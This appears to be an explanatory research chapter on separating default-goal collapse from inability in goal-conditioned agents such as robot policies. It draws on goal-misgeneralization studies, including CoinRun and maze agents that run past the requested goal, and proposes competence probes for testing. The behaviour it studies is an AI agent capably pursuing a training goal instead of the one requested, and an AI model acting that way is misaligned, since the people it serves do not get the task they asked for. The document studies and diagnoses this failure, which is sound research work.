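# Telling default-goal collapse apart from inability to reach held-out goals

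## Two explanations for failure on an unfamiliar goal

A goal-conditioned agent is an AI system that takes its goal as an input alongside its observations. The goal may be a picture of a state to bring about, the name of an object or a written instruction. Developers hope that an agent trained on some goals will reach others too, and they check this by testing it on goals held out of training. When the agent fails on a held-out goal, it may lack an ability that the goal requires. Alternatively, it may have every ability it needs but pursue a goal from training instead, which is called default-goal collapse.

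Suppose engineers train a robot to fetch a red cup. The instruction is always "fetch the red cup", and the robot earns a reward whenever it returns with one. The engineers then place a blue cup beside the red one and ask for the blue one. In ten trials, the robot brings back the red cup six times and nothing four times, so its success rate on the new goal is zero.

That zero fits inability, since the robot's vision network may be unable to pick out a blue cup. It fits default-goal collapse equally well, since the robot may be able to fetch the blue cup easily but head for red ones whatever the instruction. The individual trials also fit both explanations. The four empty-handed returns look like inability, but the robot may have gone for the red cup each time and dropped it. The six red cups look like collapse, but a robot that cannot see blue cups would also bring the only cup it can see.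 More trials of the same kind will not settle the question, because they show only what the robot fetched, not whether it could have fetched the blue cup.

### How the goal input goes unused

The robot in this example could be a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy (a rule for choosing actions) that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of what people want from these models: a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils should pick up blue ones without being retrained on a new dataset.

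A policy may not use the instruction it is given. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, argue that a policy comes to depend on its goal only where the goal adds information about which action to take. In the red-cup training, the goal adds no information because the instruction never varies, so a policy that ignores it gets the same reward as one that follows it. Fetching red cups becomes the robot's default goal, the familiar goal it tends to pursue whatever goal it receives.

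Training on many goals does not necessarily cure this. Operators who collect robot data usually repeat one task in a fixed scene, as Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, observe, so a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the information that the instruction and action share beyond what the image supplies. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If every scene goes with a single task, the right side is close to zero, so the left side must be too. The policy is then nearly the same as one that depends only on the scene.

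To find out how far a robot can get that way, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on images without instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated manipulation benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a model that did receive instructions. On LIBERO, another such benchmark, the result depended on the subset:

| LIBERO subset | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
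| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long subsets, each scene goes with one task, so a model can get a high benchmark score without following instructions. In the Goal subset, the same bowls, stove and drawer serve several tasks, and a model without the instruction cannot tell whether the bowl belongs in the drawer or on the stove. Whether a model ignores the instructions it receives depends on its training data. The full model could hardly have reached 97.4% on the Goal subset without using them.

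Distant goals can also weaken the goal input. Developers often train goal-conditioned agents by hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached later in a recorded run as though it had been the goal all along. A state far ahead gives less information about the next action than a state a few steps ahead. For example, a robot can place three objects in up to six orders and end with the same arrangement, so the arrangement does not determine which object to pick up next.

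Zhou and colleagues trained policies on goals at different distances. At test time, a planner with perfect knowledge of the task gave every policy only nearby subgoals. Policies that had learned by imitation became much worse at reaching these subgoals as their training goals grew more distant, while policies that had learned from reward suffered less. In both groups, training on more distant goals also made the chosen action less sensitive to small changes in the goal input, relative to changes in the current state. The planner was necessary because distant goals are also harder to reach. On standard benchmarks, they write, this makes it "virtually impossible" to separate failures caused by difficulty from failures to use the goal, a problem that also arises with the blue cup.

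Even when training includes situations in which ignoring the instruction lowers reward, there may be too few of them. A distinguishing level is a situation in which the default goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training in which such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of all levels, total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and the learning algorithm may settle on any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can be among the acceptable ones, since it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If one training trial in 200 asked for a green cup with a red one beside it, always taking the red cup would reduce average reward by at most 0.005. The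 theorem shows that such a policy can survive training, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

Agents can have consistent preferences between goals that training did not teach them to choose between. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or one shape and then another in a second stage of training. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, where training had not determined what it should do, and ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted which object of a pair the agent would reach more often, with 89.73% accuracy on pairs left out of the scoring. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and shape generally mattered more than colour. A default goal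 therefore need not be the most recent training goal, and it may be tied to a feature rather than a particular object.

These maze agents had no goal input, so their preferences show only what an agent falls back on without instructions. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger built a simple environment where the input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the choice among them was often inexplicable, so a tester may not find a single clean default.

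### Capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization

Researchers have general names for the two explanations of why an agent fails in a new situation. In capability misgeneralization, the agent's abilities break down. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays capable but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues at DeepMind produced both failures in a single agent.

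That agent moves through a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it could earn reward by following a partner that visited the spheres in the right order. In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view, and the agent got stuck. Its navigation had stopped working, which is capability misgeneralization. In another test, they left the view unchanged but supplied a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent navigated well, followed its partner and collected negative reward. It failed the task both times, but in the second test it still navigated skilfully, which it could not have done if its abilities had collapsed.

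The distinction predates these names. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace it to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated benign failures, in which a system does not behave capably in a novel situation, from malign ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) recast the distinction as two axes, capabilities and alignment, and credited the framing partly to Evan Hubinger. In 2020 Hubinger defined the corresponding terms "capability robustness" and "objective robustness". In the 2021 abstract of *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey call capable pursuit of the wrong objective an "objective robustness failure".

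A year later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from the DeepMind group and gave the first empirical demonstrations of the phenomenon in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, a video-game agent runs past the coin its trainers wanted it to collect.

Nobody told that video-game agent to collect the coin. The training reward was the only sign of what its trainers wanted, and it fitted more than one goal. A goal-conditioned agent, by contrast, receives its goal as an input at test time. Default-goal collapse is goal misgeneralization in this kind of agent, provided that the agent could have reached the requested goal. This condition follows Shah and colleagues. Without it, a robot that cannot see blue cups would count as having the wrong goal, even though its problem is poor vision.

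Some behaviour has no consistent aim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, examined a language-model study by Betley and colleagues that reported goal misgeneralization. The review concluded that the models' behaviour may instead have been random or inconsistent, and that the definition of goal misgeneralization seemed to combine several distinct failures. Taking the wrong cup once is therefore weak evidence that a robot has a default goal. The evidence is much stronger if the robot repeatedly takes the red cup, wherever the engineers place it.

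### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Engineers often need to know which failure they are facing, because a fix for one can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted outcomes. The agent then chooses actions whose predicted outcomes score well. A better transition model will probably reduce capability misgeneralization, because the agent's plans work out more often. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

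The argument applies even if the cup robot does not contain two such components. Engineers who mistake its collapse for inability will give it a better camera and more practice at grasping. It may then bring the red cup ten times out of ten, but its success rate on blue cups will still be zero. If the engineers look only at the blue-cup rate, they may well order more practice. The opposite mistake also wastes effort, because training the robot to give the instruction more weight does little if it cannot see the blue cup.

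Remedies for collapse aim to strengthen the link between the goal and the behaviour. Lian and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favours actions from which one could infer the instruction. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look unlike the training data, this raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary that searches for training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. An agent that pursues the wrong goal falls short on levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one, so the adversary makes those levels more common in training. In their experiments, this protected against goal misgeneralization better than sampling levels at random, but did not eliminate it.

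The two sets of remedies overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose their own targets and sometimes misjudge which ones they can reach. The thesis argues that correcting those misjudgements reduces both kinds of misgeneralization, because evaluating a target draws on the agent's abilities, and an agent that evaluates targets well is less likely to favour a bad one.

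The diagnosis also affects how worrying a failure is. Langosco and colleagues point out that incompetence leads to accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states. Mikulik suggests that, for some systems, total confusion in a new situation might be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. But Mikulik also conceded that, unlike an ordinary performance score, the two axes had no obvious grounding in measurable quantities. For the cup robot, measurement first requires deciding what "could have fetched the blue cup" means, and in particular whether a robot with a working arm that has never learned the word "blue" counts as able.

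## Deciding what will count as ability and as pursuit of another goal

Testers should settle what "able" means and what counts as pursuing another goal before they run any trials, because otherwise they can choose whichever meanings suit the result. Three existing definitions of goal misgeneralization can classify the same agent differently. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent earn little reward while behaving as if it seeks a goal. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that it be capable of reaching the intended goal. A simpler definition, for goal-conditioned policies, compares the agent's success on the requested goal with its success on another goal.

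### Goal-seeker or fixed routine

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent trained to maximise a reward function $R$. In a new environment, the agent appears to optimise a different reward function, $R'$, and so earns little of the intended reward. They define "appears to optimise" precisely using a method from *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Orseau, McGill and Legg.

The method starts from an observation by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People can predict what a system will do from its mechanism, or they can treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Physics predicts the path of a falling stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the curve of the path unexplained. For a network that plays Go, a full mechanical description would be a long list of numbers, and "it wants to win" is far shorter. Orseau and colleagues turn this into a comparison of probabilities between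 "devices", which map inputs directly to outputs, and "agents", which choose outputs that serve a goal. In simplified notation, the two formulas that Langosco and colleagues use are:

$$P(\tau \mid \text{agent}) = \sum_{R} w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R)$$

$$P(\tau \mid \text{device}) = \sum_{d} w(d)\,P(\tau \mid d)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did. In the first formula, $R$ is one of the goals under consideration, written as a reward function. The prior $w(R)$ is the weight an observer gives to $R$ before seeing any behaviour, and $P(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce $\tau$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all goals gives the agent mixture, $P(\tau \mid \text{agent})$, which is the probability of the behaviour if the system is seeking some goal or other. The second formula gives the device mixture in the same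 way: $d$ is one of the possible routines, and $w(d)$ is its prior weight. An observer who initially considers agents and devices equally likely can then apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid \text{agent})}{P(\tau \mid \text{agent}) + P(\tau \mid \text{device})}$$

A policy meets the formal definition of goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and the agent mixture is larger than the device mixture on average over its test trajectories.

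A small calculation shows why purposeful movement favours the agent mixture. Suppose something takes 20 steps across a grid, and each is the only best step towards one particular square out of 400. Suppose also that a goal-seeker takes a best step with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and that every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of 20 best steps in a row is then $\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{20}\,d\varepsilon = 1/21$. With equal weight on all 400 squares, this one goal adds $1/8{,}400$ to the probability that the agent mixture gives these moves. Random guessing among four directions would produce the same 20 moves about once in a trillion attempts. A routine gives these moves a higher probability than random guessing does only if the same circumstances keep leading to the same move.

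Langosco and colleagues tried the method on a 20-by-20 grid, where a device could react only to the type of cell ahead of it. They generated four kinds of trajectory by rule. In the first, the agent takes the shortest path to the goal's usual square. In the second, the goal has moved, but the agent still takes the shortest path to the old square. In the third, the agent has memorised only one route and starts somewhere else, so it moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses that route. In the fourth, the agent takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability under each mixture, so a lower number means a better explanation.

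| Trajectory | $-\ln P(\tau \mid \text{agent})$ | $-\ln P(\tau \mid \text{device})$ | $P(\text{agent} \mid \tau)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the goal-misgeneralization row, the agent mixture's log-probability is higher by 15.9, so the behaviour is $e^{15.9}$, or about eight million, times as probable for a goal-seeker as for a device. In the capability-failure row, the device mixture's is higher by about 3. By Bayes' rule, a gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.047. The reported 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of about 2.6, which is within rounding.

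The robust agent also scores 0.9999, so this probability cannot identify goal misgeneralization without the reward. The capability failure, a random wanderer, gets a low figure because both explanations do badly and the agent explanation does slightly worse. Guessing 50 moves at random among four directions has a total log loss of $50 \ln 4 \approx 69$, the same as the device mixture. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random moves, with a probability of 0.92 for a device, but found that a system that ran in circles and another that turned whenever it met a wall were clearly devices.

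The cup robot might repeat one memorised arm movement, which usually ends at the red cup because the red cup usually stands there. This is a habit, and the robot will close its gripper on air when the engineers move the cup. A robot that follows the red cup around the table is much better described as seeking it.

The method can also miss a goal-seeker that switches goals partway through a trajectory. Orseau and colleagues examined a trajectory that headed for a magenta balloon and then turned towards a green one. When the agent mixture allowed only one goal per trajectory, the device explanation fit better, scoring 64.5 against 92.1 (lower is better). When they allowed the goal to switch, the agent explanation fit better, at 30.3. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching. An agent that pursues a mixture of training goals, like many of those that Dorn and colleagues studied, could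 therefore look like a device if it switches between them.

Another problem is that an agent can move purposefully and earn little reward while seeking the right goal. One of Orseau and colleagues' trajectories took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the agent explanation still won. A robot that always heads for the blue cup but runs out of time would meet both formal conditions for goal misgeneralization. Testers can exclude it by calculating which goal the behaviour points to:

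$$P(R \mid \tau, \text{agent}) = \frac{w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R)}{P(\tau \mid \text{agent})}$$

For default-goal collapse, most of this probability should fall on a training goal.

In the grid experiment, the arithmetic separated clean cases, whose trajectories came from rules and not from trained networks. For their video-game agents, Langosco and colleagues proposed a likely goal and checked it by experiment instead of computing the mixtures. They acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in complex environments. Orseau and colleagues stress that the resulting probability is subjective, because it depends on the observer's priors. In most robot tests, the formulas are therefore more useful for designing trials than for calculation. Trials should vary the starting point and the position of the default goal, so that a fixed routine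 and a goal-seeker would behave differently.

### Requiring the ability to reach the intended goal

The agent mixture is high for any skilful pursuit, whether or not the agent could have done what its trainers intended. Everitt and colleagues make a related complaint in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), that earlier measures, including that of Orseau and colleagues, do not separate goal-directedness from capability. Shah and colleagues deal with the problem by making ability part of the definition.

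*Goal Misgeneralization* defines a model as capable of a task in a given setting if it can be tuned to perform the task well there quickly, relative to learning the task from scratch. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without further tuning, it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and they set no fixed threshold for "quickly".

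They also set three requirements for their examples. The model should behave well in training and badly in the new setting without further training. It should have clear capabilities that it visibly retains in the new setting. It should also score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task, so that one can attribute a goal to it.

One of their examples is a grid game in which the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also collect shields, which destroy monsters that hit it. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps rarely experiences a world without monsters. In episodes of 200 steps it outlives the monsters but keeps collecting shields, and it gathers fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. It can still collect both. It collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would have, so the attributed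 goal is "collect apples and shields", which shows that a misgeneralized goal may be a blend.

The requirement about visible capabilities is looser than the definition itself. A robot that cannot see blue cups can still visibly reach, grip and carry, but it lacks an ability it needs for the intended goal. Testers who watch its arm move smoothly could wrongly record its capabilities as robust.

Shah and colleagues took their idea of capability from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes Codex, a model that OpenAI trained to write programs. In that paper, a model is capable of a task if prompting, a little fine-tuning or some other technique can draw out a latent ability to perform it, or if the model can do another task that requires the first. The paper sets two conditions for calling a model misaligned when it produces B and the user would have preferred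 A. The model must be capable of producing A and of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B.

The second condition is easy to overlook. The Codex researchers gave the model programming problems preceded by three worked examples, which were either correct or contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The results after correct examples showed that Codex could write better code, but the researchers assumed without testing that fine-tuning could easily teach it to detect the instruction. They also thought it unlikely that buggy prompts had hurt performance much just by being unfamiliar, because the training data contained plenty of similar bugs. Neither point is safe to assume for a held-out goal,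 because the request is new by design and the robot may be unable to tell "fetch the blue cup" from "fetch the red cup".

### Comparing success on two goals

The simplest definition works directly with success rates. Let $\pi_{c_1}$ be the policy when someone requests goal $c_1$, and let $M_{c}$ measure how far it achieves goal $c$. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, for some pair of goals that can arise at test time,

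$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_{c_2}] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_{c_1}]$$

The condition holds when an agent asked for goal 1 does better on average at goal 2. The cup robot meets it, with six red cups and no blue ones.

This definition needs no prior over goals and no retraining. Because the agent takes requests, testers can request each goal in turn and record which goals it reaches. A default goal will show up as the one the agent keeps reaching whatever they request.

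The inequality is easy to satisfy, however. A robot that brings the red cup in 3% of trials and the blue cup in none also meets it. The text accompanying the formula is stricter, requiring that the agent capably pursue the second goal and succeed at it significantly more often than at most other goals. That text also assumes the agent was successfully trained on the requested goal in an earlier setting. This isn't true of a held-out goal, so only the comparison of success rates applies. That comparison can also mislead if one goal is easier to reach by accident. For example, an arm that moves at random will hit the nearer cup more often.

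The scene must also be a distinguishing level, in a stricter sense than the formal definition by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. That definition requires only that some policies pursue the default goal at the expense of the intended one, so other policies may achieve both. If the two cups stand on one tray, a robot can bring the whole tray and succeed at either request. Testers should make sure that fetching the red cup rules out fetching the blue one, for example by ending the trial when the robot delivers its first cup.

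### A robot that cannot see the new goal

The definitions differ on how to classify an agent that moves skilfully to its default goal but cannot perceive the new one. Suppose the robot's vision network represents a blue cup the same way as the table under it. The robot finds red cups wherever the engineers put them and always brings them back, whatever the request.

The robot's blue-cup reward is zero, and its movements fit "seek the red cup" far better than any routine, so it meets the definition based on the agent and device mixtures. It also meets the score comparison, at 100% against zero. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how much tuning the robot needs. If the network discards the difference between cup and table at an early stage, teaching the robot to see blue cups might take as long as training it from scratch, in which case its failure is a capability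 misgeneralization. If the difference survives in the network but the robot has never used it, a few examples may be enough, in which case the robot counts as capable.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by the agent's behaviour, so the cause of the failure matters little. The introduction to their paper describes an agent that may not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place and competently navigates to the wrong position. Their conference slides illustrate capability failure with an agent whose observations are corrupted by a change of contrast. Both agents may have a perceptual problem, but the first counts as goal misgeneralization because it still moves purposefully.

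The table applies the definitions to five versions of the cup robot. "Goal" means goal misgeneralization.

| Robot asked for a blue cup | Agent and device mixtures | Score comparison | Shah and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees blue cups and knows the word, but brings red ones | Goal | Goal | Goal |
| Sees blue cups but has never learned the word, and brings red ones | Goal | Goal | Goal, if a few examples teach it the word |
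| Cannot see blue cups and brings red ones | Goal | Goal | Not goal, unless it can quickly learn to see them |
| Reaches for the blue cup and always drops it | Goal, unless testers check which goal it sought | Not goal | Not goal, unless it can quickly learn to hold on |
| Repeats one arm movement that usually ends at the red cup | Not goal | Goal | Goal, if it could fetch blue cups |

Shah and colleagues' definition covers ability in diagnosing default-goal collapse. The mixtures help identify pursuit of another goal, because they distinguish a robot that seeks red cups from one that repeats a movement. The score comparison is best as a first screen, since it quickly shows which goals an agent may be defaulting to. It cannot show why.

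### Whether the robot would succeed if it tried

Philosophers have long analysed the claim that a person can do something as meaning that they would do it if they tried. This analysis can be adapted to machine-learning models without assuming that they have a will. A model counts as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. The model is able to do the task if, under some background conditions, such as a particular wording of the request, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

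Testers can check whether a system is trying, in this sense, by observing its behaviour. Its output should change when they alter something relevant to the task and stay the same when they alter something irrelevant. If the robot is trying to fetch the blue cup, its arm should follow that cup to a new position but move the same way when only the tablecloth changes. Testers exclude the trials that fail this test and calculate the success rate on the rest.

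This probably removes six of the original ten trials, the ones in which the robot brought the red cup. If the engineers swap the cups and the arm still goes to the red one, those six trials were not attempts to fetch the blue cup, so they give no evidence that such an attempt would fail. For the four trials in which the robot brought nothing, the engineers need to know which cup the arm was heading for. If it reached for the blue cup and dropped it, that was a failed attempt, which is evidence of inability.

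There may be no attempts left, in which case the claim that the robot would succeed if it tried is untested. Accepting that claim by default would credit a collapsed robot with every possible ability. The engineers have to look for conditions in which the robot does try, perhaps with a different wording or scene. If it succeeds there, it has a general ability that the original conditions prevented it from using. Philosophers call such an ability "masked", and the term describes default-goal collapse well.

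The robot that cannot see blue cups exposes a known weakness in the conditional analysis. Someone with a severe phobia of lifts would ride in one successfully if they tried, but they may be unable to try. Similarly, no change of scene will make the robot's arm follow a cup that its network cannot detect. One repair is to count an agent as able only if some action is practically available to it and would accomplish the task. The agent must also be able to accomplish the task reliably. Otherwise the robot would qualify whenever the blue cup is on the left, because it can reach left and pick up whatever is there. When the engineers move the cup between trials, no single reach works every time, and choosing the right one requires seeing the cup, so the robot does not have the ability to fetch blue cups.

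For the same reason, the engineers may not do the robot's work for it. If they tell it to "move twelve centimetres left and close the gripper", it may grasp a blue cup, but they will have located the cup for it.

The conditional analysis and the tuning criterion can still give different answers about the robot that sees blue cups but has never learned the word. Suppose it ignores every wording the engineers try, but ten training examples would teach it the word. By Shah and colleagues' tuning criterion, it is capable. Under the conditional analysis, retraining produces a new model, so the current robot lacks the ability, although such quick learning is indirect evidence that it had most of what it needed. Neither answer is wrong, so engineers should write down which kind of ability they mean. What the robot can do now matters for deciding whether to deploy it tomorrow, but what it could quickly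 learn may matter more for deciding how to improve it.

### What a preference for the default goal means

If a robot can fetch either a red or a blue cup and keeps bringing the red one, we can say it prefers red cups. "Prefers" is shorthand for a tendency to reach one goal more often than others within the agent's reach, across different positions and requests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls systematic tendencies of this kind "propensities" and contrasts them with capabilities, underlying properties that predict whether a system will succeed at a task of a given difficulty. A robot that cannot see blue cups has no preference between red and blue in this sense, because it can fetch only the red ones.

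The word does not imply that the network contains a stored goal, weighs up the cups or wants anything. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it.

Inferring an agent's goal from its network requires care, because different parts of the network can represent different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained a video-game agent with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, yet the agent went through it in every one of the 114 episodes in which it got that far. Someone looking for the agent's goal inside the network would have found "reach the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor,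 but only "move right" described what the agent did.

A tendency can also be too weak to count as a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a language model navigate small text-based mazes. Some contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards it. But the model still reached the requested goal in 98.9% of runs, so getting the key had not replaced that goal. Arghal and colleagues also write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems, and that consistent failure may reflect limited capability.

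To test for default-goal collapse, testers therefore need a threshold as well as a direction. For instance, they might require the robot to bring the red cup in at least 80% of blue-cup trials, with the cups in varied positions. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but testers should set it before the first trial.

### Which abilities to specify in advance

"Able to fetch the blue cup" is still too broad to test, because the robot could fail at several points. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score is supposed to mean and what skills the tasks involve. Evaluators can't tell from an average success rate on a set of tasks which skills a system has mastered unless they have specified those skills.

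Everitt and colleagues split tasks in this way to test language models. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block. All the models took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task, so their poor estimates in the larger task did not show the limit of their ability.

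This approach assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together. If it does not, it may pass every separate test and still fail the whole task because it cannot plan. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A robot policy may leave no such log, so its ability to combine the steps needs a separate test.

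For a held-out goal, testers should specify at least four abilities, each with its own pass mark:

- **Perceiving the target.** The robot can distinguish the blue cup from the table and from other cups, at the distances and in the lighting of the test.
- **Understanding the request.** The robot can connect "fetch the blue cup" with that cup and tell this request from "fetch the red cup". The testers state whether it must do so already or may first learn from a few examples.
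- **Planning the route.** From the test's starting positions, the robot can find a sequence of movements that leads to the cup and back, including any detour around obstacles.
- **Executing it.** The robot can carry out those movements, grip a cup of that size and weight, and deliver it within the time limit.

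## Testing ability under conditions close to training

Each of these four abilities needs a competence probe, which tests whether the agent has an ability the held-out goal requires, in a setting where the default goal cannot explain the result. The setting should stay close to training, with the same layout and familiar objects and movements, and testers should vary one ability at a time. If engineers change the lighting, the table and the cup together and the robot fails, they cannot tell which change caused the failure.

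### Building a probe for each ability

Planning and execution are the easiest abilities to test, because fetching a red cup and fetching a blue cup take the same movements. The engineers put a red cup of the same size and weight as the blue cup wherever the blue cup will later stand, and ask for it as they did in training. Because the red cup is the default goal, the robot will try to fetch it, but it will succeed only if it can reach, grip and carry a cup from that position. Adding an obstacle in some trials separates planning from execution, since a robot that succeeds on an open table but gets stuck behind a box has trouble finding a route.

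Perception is harder to test, since a robot that always brings red cups doesn't show whether it can see blue ones. The blue cup has to affect a movement the robot already makes. If the robot learned to steer around obstacles in training, the engineers can place the blue cup in the path to the red one and move it between trials. If the arm goes around the blue cup every time, it must be responding to it. The robot may still be unable to tell a blue cup from a blue bowl, which would need another test.

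To test whether the robot understands requests, the engineers need two requests from its training that call for different behaviour in the same scene. They can't do this with a robot trained only on "fetch the red cup". If training also included green cups, they can set out one of each colour and ask for them in turn. A robot that brings the right cup both times is using the colour word, at least for red and green, but the test doesn't show whether it can use "blue".

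The engineers should set the pass marks before they run the held-out goal, and the marks should be high because small failure rates compound. If each of the four abilities works in 90% of trials and they fail independently, all four work together in only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of trials, so inability alone could explain failure on about a third of the blue-cup trials. Higher marks also take more trials to confirm. With 95% confidence, 20 successes in 20 trials rule out a true success rate below about 86%, but ruling out a rate below 95% takes 59 successes in a row.

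An agent that passes a separate probe for each ability may still return to its default when it has to combine them. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) trained language models on new rules, including one that made a battery's usable charge depend on the current. After six passes through the training material, the models applied this rule in 89% of their answers to questions about it. When a question combined two currents, about two fifths of the answers matched the familiar law, which treats capacity as constant. Testers should therefore add a probe that combines all the steps on a familiar goal.

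### CoinRun: counting two kinds of failure

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns reward. A program generates new levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but at test time the researchers moved it to a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

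The researchers counted two kinds of failure, on different levels:

| Failure | What the agent did | Where they counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end | Training levels |
| Goal | Missed the coin and reached the end | Levels with the coin moved |

On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same place, so an agent that dies on these levels lacks skill whichever goal it pursues. On the changed levels, an agent that reaches the end can evidently still jump and dodge. But neither result establishes whether the agent could have reached the coin in its new position, because a coin on a high ledge may require a jump that the agent never needs on its way to the end.

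Some coins lie directly in the agent's path, so an agent that ignores coins will still pick some up. To account for this, the researchers worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed fewer than this baseline predicted, so it was not completely indifferent to the coin, although it usually ran past. In a maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those in which it would have reached the red line by accident because it had to cross it to get to the gem.

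Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal failures, and doing so in more levels reduced them further. The same kind of network can therefore learn to collect coins in many places with little extra variety in training, which makes it less likely that the task was too hard for the original agent. But the improved agents were trained separately, so their success does not prove that the original could have done the same.

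The agent always ran to the end, which fitted two defaults, "move right" and "go to the wall". It also always continued through the permeable wall, so the default was "move right". Testers need to know which default an agent has before they can design a competence probe. If they had assumed "go to the wall" and placed a coin on the far side of a permeable wall, an agent that just moves right would run into the coin and appear to have sought it. A coin to the left of the starting point would be a better test.

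### Checking maze agents against both goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied a double check to agents in three maze games. In each game, a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. Some levels reward the intended goal and the default goal alike, while others distinguish them.

| Game | Levels where the goals agree | Levels where they differ | Measure of the default goal |
|---|---|---|---|
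| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese in a random place | Reaching the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reaching the dish |
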